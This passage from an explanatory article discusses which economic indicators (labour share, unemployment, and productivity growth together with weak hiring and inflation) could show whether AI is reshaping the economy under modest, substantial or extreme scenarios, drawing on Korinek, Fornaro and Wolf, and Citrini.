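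The labour share is a weaker test for the milder scenarios. If it kept falling at its 2000 to 2023 pace, it would drop by about 1.4 percentage points between mid-2026 and 2030 even without AI, which is more than AI contributes in the modest scenario. The model's formulas imply that by the start of 2029 AI would have lowered the share by a little over two points in the substantial scenario and by eight or nine in the extreme one, and only the extreme scenario's effect would be unmistakable.

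Unemployment figures would also make it hard to tell the modest and substantial scenarios apart, because the two differ by only 0.7 percentage points in 2030 and an ordinary recession would add more than that. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* quotes Korinek as expecting the next year or two to show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing, but warns that unrelated shocks could hide the early signals.

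A rise in unemployment to 10%, as in Citrini's story, would be obvious but would not by itself show that AI had caused a shortage of spending. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the early signs are an unusual combination of rapid productivity growth, weak hiring and inflation. The United States had weak hiring and inflation in 2026, but Roytburg attributes the inflation to oil, and productivity growth was only about 1.4%. If productivity growth rose to 4% or 5% while employment fell and consumers cut their spending, Citrini's argument would deserve far more attention than economists gave it in February.
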